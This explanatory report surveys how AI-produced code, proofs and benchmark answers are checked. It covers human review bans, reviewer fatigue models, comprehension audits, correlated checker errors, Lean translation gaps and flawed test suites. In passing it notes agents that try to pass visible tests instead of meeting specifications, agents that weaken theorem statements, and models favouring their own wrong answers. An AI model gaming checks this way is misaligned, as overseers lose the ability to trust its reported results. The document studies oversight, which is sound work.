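Some firms have decided that people should not read the code at all. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that StrongDM, a software company, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also name OpenAI among the companies that have built software with little or no human involvement. By contrast, the Debian operating-system project and OWASP, which publishes security guidance, require human review of every pull request. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and 74% of those policies require human involvement.

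Supporters of the ban argue that human review stops firms from getting the productivity gains promised for AI. The catch rates measured so far support a better argument, that a reviewer who catches very little takes up time and may leave everyone thinking the code was checked. Those who require human review cite security and the need for a person to be responsible for the code. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees add that they learn what is happening in their own product by reviewing, and that they would lose this even if an automated reviewer caught every bug.

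Neither rule guarantees what its supporters want. Requiring human review doesn't give people more time to do it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people already approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, and under a strict rule, many of the unreviewed ones would probably have been approved the same way. A ban makes the software only as safe as the remaining automated checks.

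The two sides may also be in different situations. A firm that decides what its agents build can design tests around that work, while an open-source project has to handle whatever strangers send it. Newman and colleagues note that much of the debate rests on claims by vendors and standards bodies and on anecdotes from social media. Settling the safety question would require measuring how many faults get through with and without human review, and they cite no such comparison.

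### When more oversight lets more danger through

Between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, a team can send people only some of the work. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show why this can be safer than sending them everything. An automated guard gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score. It lets the low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a person. Her reliability, meaning the chance that she stops a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews she has done (the load):

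reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Here C is the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. With C = 25, she catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, so at the 50th it is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. From the 65th onwards it stays at 0.2.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of which counted as dangerous. When the guard escalated all 125, the tired reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. The best result came when the guard escalated 80 actions (64%), and 42% of the dangerous actions got through. That 42% includes any that the guard let run without review.

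This happens because harmless actions use up the reviewer's best attention. Suppose a harmless action arrives early in a long queue. It takes one of her fully reliable reviews and moves every later action back one place, so she reviews the last action at a reliability of 0.2. The other actions lose a review at reliability 1 and gain one at 0.2, a net loss of 0.8.

The formula also shows that escalating fewer actions helps only if the guard can identify harmless ones reasonably well. Over 125 reviews, the reviewer's reliability averages about 48%, so she stops about 40 of the 83 dangerous actions if they are spread evenly through the queue. If the guard lets 45 actions run without review, her average over the remaining 80 is nearly 65%. She then stops at least as many dangerous actions as before, provided that no more than 20 of those 45 are dangerous. If the guard chose the 45 at random,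 about 30 of them would be dangerous, and she would stop only about 34 of the remaining dangerous actions.

Raising capacity (C) from 25 to 50 also helped. With everything escalated, it cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 57% to 39%, slightly more than choosing the best escalation rate did. Doing both cut the share to 22%.

This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers. The result depends entirely on that assumption, as Turan acknowledges, because if reliability didn't fall with load, escalating everything would always catch the most. The 125 actions are also a small set chosen to be difficult, and Turan alone decided which were dangerous. Two-thirds were dangerous, probably a far higher share than in ordinary use.

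The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how any real team would perform. For instance, the model's reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers did not. Still, if fatigue caused most of the drop in the testers' catch rate between early and late prompts, the basic argument probably holds for real reviewers too.

### Lack of time and lack of understanding

The only problem for Turan's reviewer is that she gets tired, and a colleague who took half the queue would solve much of it. Other reviewers have plenty of time but can't judge a change because they don't know how the system works or what the change is for. More time helps them only if they can use it to learn these things.

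When people are short of time, however, they can also end up understanding the code less well. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that people no longer have time to read code and learn from it during review. Having AI write the code may also reduce understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

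Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the work they approve, using "comprehension audits". They designed these audits for leading AI companies that use AI in their own research, where a person may approve work that an AI system has done almost entirely. An auditor, preferably from outside the company, picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible for it have to explain it in a meeting much like an oral exam. They get little notice, so they can't cram. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

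The auditors expect the team to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its decisions. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general often can't. For each important question, at least one team member must have an adequate answer.

If the team fails, it has to stop developing that work, and the company has to pause any release that depends on it, including internal releases, until the team fixes the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected versions. Bodkin and colleagues want to ban retaliation against individuals and keep failures out of their performance reviews, because people who fear punishment have more reason to cheat.

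Auditing a small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If teams would fail an audit on a share *f* of all work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Seventeen audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure when *f* is 25%, but only about a 58% chance when *f* is 5%. Work that isn't picked goes ahead unexamined, so the audits mainly measure how well teams understand their work and put some pressure on them to keep up. There is some evidence that this pressure would help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

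A more basic objection is that AI reviewers might make human understanding unnecessary. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, so for now people need to understand what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue similarly about alignment. This burden of proof is reasonable for a company building powerful AI systems, but harder to justify for a booking website. The auditors' time would also be hard to justify there, since Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours, or around 45 hours per audit.

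No company has piloted these audits yet. People who can explain a piece of work may not be good at spotting its faults, and the proposed pilot wouldn't test whether they are. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no gaps in understanding could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits can't detect when they don't.

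## What makes an automated check trustworthy?

If people can't read everything, they have to rely more on automated checks, and a pass can mean very different things. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what you would point to if somebody disputed the verdict. Suppose a leap-year function fails a test because the function treats 1900 as a leap year, and the developer objects. If the test came from the published rule, you can show her the rule. If a model wrote the test from memory, you can only point to the model's output, even though the two tests could be the same line of code.

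### Seven things a verdict can rest on

Each of Mughal and Bilal's seven sources of authority is a possible reason to trust an automated check. The table applies them to the faulty leap-year function, which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4.

| Source of authority | What it can catch | What it misses | Does it catch the fault at 1900? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specification | Departures from the written description | Anything the description omits or gets wrong | Yes, if the rule covers century years |
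| The current implementation, including its existing tests | Later changes in behaviour | Faults that are already there | No |
| A separate reference program | Disagreements between the two programs | Faults that both share | Yes, unless the reference has the same fault |
| An earlier version | Changes since that version | Old faults (and it flags deliberate changes) | Only if the earlier version got 1900 right |
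| Criteria a person supplies for this check | Whatever the person thought to ask for | Whatever she forgot | Yes, if she asked about century years |
| The model's own knowledge | Mistakes on familiar subjects | Anything the model has wrong or couldn't know | Probably |
| Intrinsic signs, such as a crash | Gross failures | Wrong answers that look normal | No |

The second row matters a lot for coding agents. Tests that an agent writes by reading its finished code are useful when somebody later changes the function, but they are not evidence that it works now. A separate reference can also mislead. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, so a developer who used it as the reference would see the faulty function pass.

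Of the 83 studies in the review, 35 rely mainly on a specification, usually an informal one such as a code comment or a written requirement. Another 17 rely on the current implementation and 17 on the model's knowledge. Just over half of the studies do without a specification, which makes their methods usable on ordinary software, but Mughal and Bilal warn that a check based only on a model's knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it.

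They also argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust a verdict. They present this ordering as a conceptual claim and didn't measure error rates, and they accept that a defective specification can be worse than a well-tested reference program. Knowing the source helps you see how a dispute about a verdict could be settled, but you still have to measure how often the verdict is wrong.

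The source is easily confused with the mechanism, which is how the check computes pass or fail. "An AI judge approved it" describes only the mechanism, because the judge may have compared the output with a written requirement, applied criteria that a person gave it, or relied on what it learned in training. "The tests passed" also leaves the source unclear, since the studies' tests rest on every source in the table except intrinsic signs, which no study used as its main source.

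The same distinction applies outside software. A program that checks an invoice can compare it with the contract (a specification), the purchase order (a separate reference) or last month's invoice (an earlier version), or it can confirm only that the lines add up. All four checks may display "invoice verified", but only the first two could reveal that the supplier has been charging the wrong price for years.

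### What a specification leaves open

Even a check that rests on a good specification covers less than people often assume. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe four gaps between what people want and what happens when the software runs. Let R be the requirement, meaning what people actually need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the environment, and P the program. A correct development needs two things:

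- S and W together guarantee R.
- P satisfies S.

The requirement gap lies between R and S. The specification for the leap-year function may be correct even though the customers' real problem is that memberships bought on 29 February never renew. The conformance gap lies between S and P, and the mistake about 1900 is an example of it.

The evaluation gap lies between S and the tests the builder can see. A suite that covers only 2000, 2023 and 2024 can pass a function that breaks the written rule. Finally, the model gap lies between W and the real environment ("model" means a picture of the world, not an AI model). If a partner in Thailand sends years in the Buddhist calendar, 2024 arrives as 2567, and a correct function will not classify it as a leap year.

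Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. The check can't detect that the specification requires the wrong thing (the requirement gap), and because it runs outside the production environment, it can't test the model of that environment (the model gap). Even a complete mathematical proof that the program satisfies its specification would leave both gaps open. Sion and April assign the requirement gap to a person, who approves in advance what the checks must demonstrate, and the model gap to incidents and data from live use.

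One way to close the evaluation gap is to hide the final tests from the builder, because an agent that can see its tests may try to pass them instead of meeting the specification. But hidden tests are still only a sample, so they can miss errors.

### Separately written programs fail together

An obvious response to an imperfect check is to add another one. If each of two checks catches 80% of bad outputs and they miss different things at random, both will miss only 4%. If they miss the same things, both will miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. In general,

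share that both miss = share the first misses × share of *those* that the second also misses

The last term can be far higher than the second check's overall miss rate, and this is what independence is about.

In 1986, some engineers were proposing to test safety-critical software by writing it twice and accepting any output on which the two versions agreed. In a classic experiment that year, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same small anti-missile program from one specification without discussing it with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

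Of the students' 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Comparing two programs can work badly when they fail on the same inputs, as one pair did. A program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and a program from California failed on 936, including all 323 of those. By chance, you would expect them to share less than one failure. Comparing their outputs would have exposed the Virginia program's errors only where the two programs gave different wrong answers.

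The students made similar mistakes because they found the same things difficult, not because they had copied from each other. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is not equivalent once the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused either mistake.

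The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that reliability may fall short of what independence predicts, not that writing several versions is useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

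In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Agents from different companies, writing in different languages, made the same geometric mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, and they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be bigger.

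Letting three programs vote still helped, but it removed individual mistakes much better than shared ones. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one terrible program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two programs in a group can outvote it. About a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, averaging about 416 failures each, because at least two of their three members shared a mistake.

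Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested more broadly whether LLM-written programs fail independently, using twelve mostly small or older models on 224 programming-contest problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and 72% did on edge cases. A vote among five programs raised the proportion fully correct from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement possible if failures were independent, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

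It isn't clear whether better models will make more independent errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which included multiple-choice questions, found that errors overlapped more between more accurate models, and also between models from the same developer. The two studies used different tasks and measures of overlap, so both could be right.

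### A fresh context or a different model?

Sion and April preregistered an experiment on how separate a checker needs to be from the builder. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services from written specifications, along with its own tests for them: document storage with payments, room booking, and equipment loans. A second instance of the same model wrote tests from the specifications before seeing any of the builder's work, then added more after reading the finished code. Sion and April ran both sets of tests on 46 faulty versions of the services, each with one planted fault subtle enough to pass a basic set of tests. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

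The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults, and the fresh verifier's tests detected 95.4%. The verifier's tests did better on 11 faults and the builder's on one. They tied on the other 34, including every fault in the loans service.

One of the faults involved a label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The specification ties this label to the user, not to the login session. The builder understood this and coded it correctly, but its tests never checked it, so a version that tied the label to the session passed all of them.

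The experiment doesn't prove that the fresh context caused the ten-point gain. Unlike the builder, the verifier used about 126,000 extra tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run and received examples of faults that its tests had missed. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra effort, and a fairer comparison would have let the builder use the same number of extra tokens for more tests. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a new session was only slightly better at reviewing work than the session that produced it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Song's study is weaker evidence, though, because it is a single-author preprint and some of its records are of uncertain origin.

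Sion and April also tried GPT-5.5, a model from another provider, as the verifier. It detected 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests did. They compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task or done less work on it (it used a little over half as many tokens).

A more serious reason not to generalise from this result is that the experiment couldn't measure whether a model overlooks its own kind of mistake. The best argument for using a different model as the verifier is that it may not share the builder's misunderstandings, but every program the builder delivered was correct. All the faults came from Sion and April or from two other models, so the experiment measured only how thorough each verifier was.

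Studies that use mistakes models made themselves give more support to having a different model do the checking. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had produced itself, even in a fresh context where it wasn't told who wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by strong reasoning models brought the largest gains when the answers came from another model family, and the smallest when the models checked their own answers.

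Song's results suggest using both a new session and a different model. One review by the same model in a new session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of 150 planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model weren't significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the outside model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. A new session takes little effort and is probably worth using by default. A different model is a good second choice if it is about as capable as the first.

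### When the check is wrong

Checks also reject good work. Sion and April found that between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, mostly because they required behaviour that the specification left open. For example, two correct programs failed tests that required the service to accept passwords made of characters the computer can't encode.

A release gate usually requires every test to pass, so its false-block rate can be far higher than the error rate of any single test. If 0.7% of tests are wrong and the errors fall at random, a suite of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test.

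The test harness, the program that runs the tests, caused even more trouble. It couldn't run tests written in one common style and recorded 282 of them as failures, so the gate that used the fresh verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. After Sion and April fixed the harness, the gate still blocked 8 of the 15. During the experiment, when the builder received the supposed failures, it replied that the tests were crashing because of how the harness called them. It left its code alone, but a less confident builder might have changed a program that worked.

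The builder made no mistakes of its own, so Sion and April could measure how often the gate blocked good releases, but not how often it would stop a bad one. The 95.4% is therefore not an estimate of the share of faulty releases that such a gate would catch.

### How to measure a check

Mutation testing plants faults in software automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, changes one small thing in each, and runs the tests on every copy. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants the tests kill.

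Suppose a developer tests a correct leap-year function with the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. One mutant drops the exception for century years, and the test for 1900 kills it. Another drops the exception for years divisible by 400, and the test for 2000 kills it. A third replaces 400 with 200 and survives, because it still gives the right answer for all four years. The developer learns that she should add a test for a year like 1800.

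Replacing 400 with 16 creates another mutant that survives, but no test could kill this one, because a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. Testers call it an equivalent mutant and try to leave such mutants out of the score. Deciding which survivors are equivalent can take a person a lot of time.

Mutation testing is a stricter standard than code coverage. Coverage measures how much of the program the tests run, but a test can run every line without checking whether the output is correct. Only 13 of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review used mutation testing to check their oracles.

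A high mutation score can overstate how well a check catches faults. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder's tests had a typical mutation score of 95.2% but caught only 85.1% of the planted faults. Mutants are mostly crude, while people had made sure the planted faults would pass the basic tests. Real mistakes could be easier or harder to catch than either, so the best faults to plant are probably copies of mistakes the producer has made.

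Measuring the false-block rate requires outputs known to be good. Sion and April found that some tests were wrong by running every test on a correct reference version of each service. A company that commissions new software has no such version, but it can use worked examples that an expert has confirmed, or earlier outputs that have held up in use. It should also treat a test that crashes as a broken test, not as a failure of the program.

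A check has to be tested on a fairly large number of both planted faults and good outputs. If it stops all of 46 planted faults, its true catch rate could still plausibly be as low as 94%. If it accepts all of 15 good outputs, its false-block rate could still be as high as 18%.

A check's measured score also applies only to the model whose outputs it was tested on. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, had models write small Python checks and then refine them on outputs already labelled right or wrong. On a test of whether an AI system calls other software correctly, GPT-5.4's first drafts scored 30 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Refinement raised this to 85. On another model's outputs, the refined checks scored 50, the same as the first drafts. Many of the other checks they tested transferred better, but you can't know whether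 yours will without measuring again when the model producing the outputs changes.

All of this also applies to other work where someone can turn a good output into a definitely bad one. For example, an accounts department can swap two digits in an invoice, and a translation agency can delete a "not". Planting a fault in a strategy memo is much harder, because people may not agree that the altered version is worse.

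Finally, a check should come with a list of what it didn't cover, because a pass rate of 100% reflects only what was tested. Sion and April propose a report that marks each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, and gives the evidence for each. In their example, the report records that nobody has tested what happens when several servers retry the same payment at once, because the test environment can't reproduce it. They leave out an overall trust score because there is no evidence on how to combine such different results into one number.

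## In which kinds of work can automated checks be trusted?

How much an automated check covers depends mostly on the kind of work. A proof checker leaves little unchecked except whether the theorem is the one people wanted, while a search that confirms a cited paper exists doesn't check whether the paper supports the claim. How often work that passes is still wrong also varies, and researchers have measured this in several fields.

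### Formal proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. People can get help writing a proof from anywhere, including an AI model. Lean turns what they write into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a short list of logical rules. You have to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof. Mughal and Bilal suggest probing an oracle by considering what happens if somebody disputes its verdict. With Lean, you can point to the kernel's rules and run the check again.

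Lean's kernel can't check whether a definition matches what its author meant. If someone defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4, Lean will accept a proof that 1900 was a leap year, even though it wasn't.

Lean also accepts unfinished work. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will still process the file without an error. The gap may be in a minor result that the main theorem relies on. An author can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as given, even if it is the very statement she was supposed to prove. A program can find both by tracing everything a theorem depends on. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) did this for three Lean projects. Some theorems depended on a "sorry" elsewhere, but no project had added axioms beyond the three standard ones that mathlib, Lean's main library, also assumes.

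So a person mainly has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, which is where most of the known failures are.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and that many have Lean proofs. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

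OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. It isn't clear who found the sign error. OpenAI says its internal audit found it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

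Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because the number of problems found so far depends on how many manuscripts people have read closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about those that Lean hasn't checked.

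For those results, experts have to read the argument, which can be very slow. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Experts can also change their minds. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems and warned, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts how one attempt that had looked likely to be correct seemed less so after experts criticised it.

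It would also help to know how often the model fails. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve. If outsiders could also see how many of its attempted proofs were wrong, they could estimate how likely an unchecked proof is to be wrong.

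In late October, OpenAI went back to requiring human approval for an even bigger claim. It says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists are withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct.

### When Lean checks a different proof

Even if a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one on the page. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and treats both factors as nonnegative, but this product is −1 at x = 0. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

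When a user asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof, it used the correct factorisation instead. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem is true, but anyone who took this as a check of the written argument would have been misled.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof that OpenAI published in September. The proof claims that a smooth solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. To control the output of one operation, the written proof uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it proves a weaker result, and it uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, the Lean bound includes a quantity that the written bound doesn't, and neither bound clearly implies the other.

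They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If you only want to know whether the theorem is true, a Lean proof of the right statement is enough, however bad the paper is. But mathematicians also reuse the steps of a proof, and Lean hasn't checked the four-derivative estimate in the written proof, which somebody might reuse.

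A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) says an outside check would involve compiling the code in a clean environment, auditing its imports and axioms, and comparing its statements with the official versions of the prize problem. Twelve days after the announcement, its author could find no report that anyone outside OpenAI had done this.

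Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous. Their argument concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it doesn't establish how often translations of real papers go wrong.

### How often is the formal statement wrong?

In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each one in depth. AI models then checked the statements and found mistakes that the reviewers had missed in 11 of the 50 (22%).

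The models also found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption needed to make the theorem true. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem's upper bound includes the logarithm of a number that could be 1, which would make the bound zero even though the quantity it bounds is positive. An expert reader assumes the number is at least 2, but Lean requires that to be stated.

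AI can translate papers into Lean fairly accurately, at least in one field. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate 20 papers on mathematical optimisation. All 20 projects compiled with no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) left in them. Two experts compared each paper with its translation and judged 473 of the 494 definitions, theorems and other items to be faithful. The other 21 (4.3%) had also passed Lean's checks. They were spread over seven of the 20 papers, and in the worst paper a quarter of the items were unfaithful.

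The 22% and 4.3% figures don't show that AI agents translate better than mathematicians, because the journal's theorems cover much more of modern mathematics and the two figures come from different kinds of audit. Bai and colleagues relied on expert reviewers, and expert reviewers missed 11 mistakes in the other study, so the true figure for the 20 papers may be higher than 4.3%.

The mistakes that survive a successful proof probably tend to make the theorem too weak. If a translation makes a theorem false, somebody is likely to notice that they can't prove it, but a weaker theorem is just easier to prove. Bai and colleagues let their agents add assumptions to a statement after repeated failed attempts to prove it. Some additions restored what the paper had left implicit, but in one case the agents assumed key facts that they should have proved. In a small audit in *Beyond Correctness* (2026),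 three of seven successful formalisations were unfaithful, including one that proved an equivalence in only one direction.

A weakened statement can look almost identical to the original. One theorem that Venturim and colleagues examined requires a single constant that works in every case, but the Lean version allows a different constant for each case. They also had AI models classify how well 98 items from papers were covered in Lean, and the models were right about 92% of the time. However, half of those items were easy to classify because they weren't in the Lean projects at all. Venturim and colleagues still want a person to confirm any item that a model reports as fully formalised.

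All of this requires someone to be able to state the result in Lean. Browning and colleagues sorted 207 recent papers by how hard their main results would be to state in Lean. They have not stated any of the main results from the 74 papers in the two hardest categories, because mathlib lacks too many of the necessary definitions. Outside mathematics, the method applies mainly to software and hardware with a precise specification.

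### Software tests that reject correct work

A passing test suite shows that the software behaved as the tests require on the inputs they use. Much of what people know about errors in such tests comes from benchmarks for coding agents, such as SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks taken from real changes to open-source projects. In each task, a model gets the code and a description of a problem, and its solution passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see.

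In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, even though people had already screened the tasks to remove such tests.

Developers often write such tests to check one fix, so the tests may require details that aren't in the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message.

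OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It didn't review the other 445 tasks the same way, so more may be broken.

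The best models had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, only 70% are sound, so the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Either those tests were too lenient, or the models met requirements that the tasks didn't state.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found less of a problem with tests rejecting valid solutions. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it had maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, review a few failed solutions covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid solution in only one task, though with a sample that small, the true share could still be nearly 20%. An overly strict test can also accept most correct solutions and reject only those that differ in a detail it requires. So METR's figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's, which comes from tasks that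 had already proved suspiciously hard for models.

### Software tests that accept faulty work

Overly strict tests usually get noticed because somebody asks why good code keeps failing, but a test that is too lenient produces no visible failure. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the agent review found.

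METR measured the combined effect by asking four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency.

To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides a model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%.

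Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught those faults. Others were verbose or ignored the project's style, which tests aren't usually meant to detect. The result therefore doesn't measure what share of faults tests can catch. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these problems, and newer models may do better anyway.

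The 68% figure can also be used to estimate how often human approval blocks good work. If the projects were right to merge those 47 changes, the maintainers wrongly blocked about 32% of them. That probably overstates their errors, because they were reviewing old problems without their usual tools, and asking for changes isn't the same as refusing. But a project that sends everything to one maintainer should still expect that another maintainer would disagree fairly often.

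Much simpler automated rules also have both kinds of fault. A web form can reject a correct surname because it contains an apostrophe, or accept a wrong phone number because it has ten digits.

### Answer keys

A program can easily compare a model's answer with an answer key, but the check is reliable only if whoever wrote the key got the answers right. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may not have changed an answer, so the share of wrong answers in the key could be lower, but 42% is still a very high figure for a benchmark that many people used to compare the best models.

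Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of the problems and its wrong answers never match a model's. A model that solves 60% of the problems gets 54% marked correct and 46% marked wrong, and only 6 of those 46 points come from errors in the key. A model that solves 99% gets about 89% marked correct and 11% marked wrong, and nearly all of those 11 points come from errors in the key.

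The same applies to any firm that checks an AI system against its own records. If clerks mistype 2% of invoice totals and the AI misreads 0.5%, about four in five disagreements will be the clerks' mistakes. It makes sense to check both answers when they disagree, rather than automatically counting the disagreement against the AI. But agreement between several models doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, because models often make the same mistakes.

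You also can't tell much from a correct final answer about how the model reached it. The faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1, for example, ends in a true statement. That may not matter if you only need the answer, but somebody has to check the method if you want to use it on the next problem.

### Measuring the result

Some work can be checked without a known answer to compare against, because you can try the output and see how well it does. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best method of that kind took 49. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra, so there is almost no room for error.

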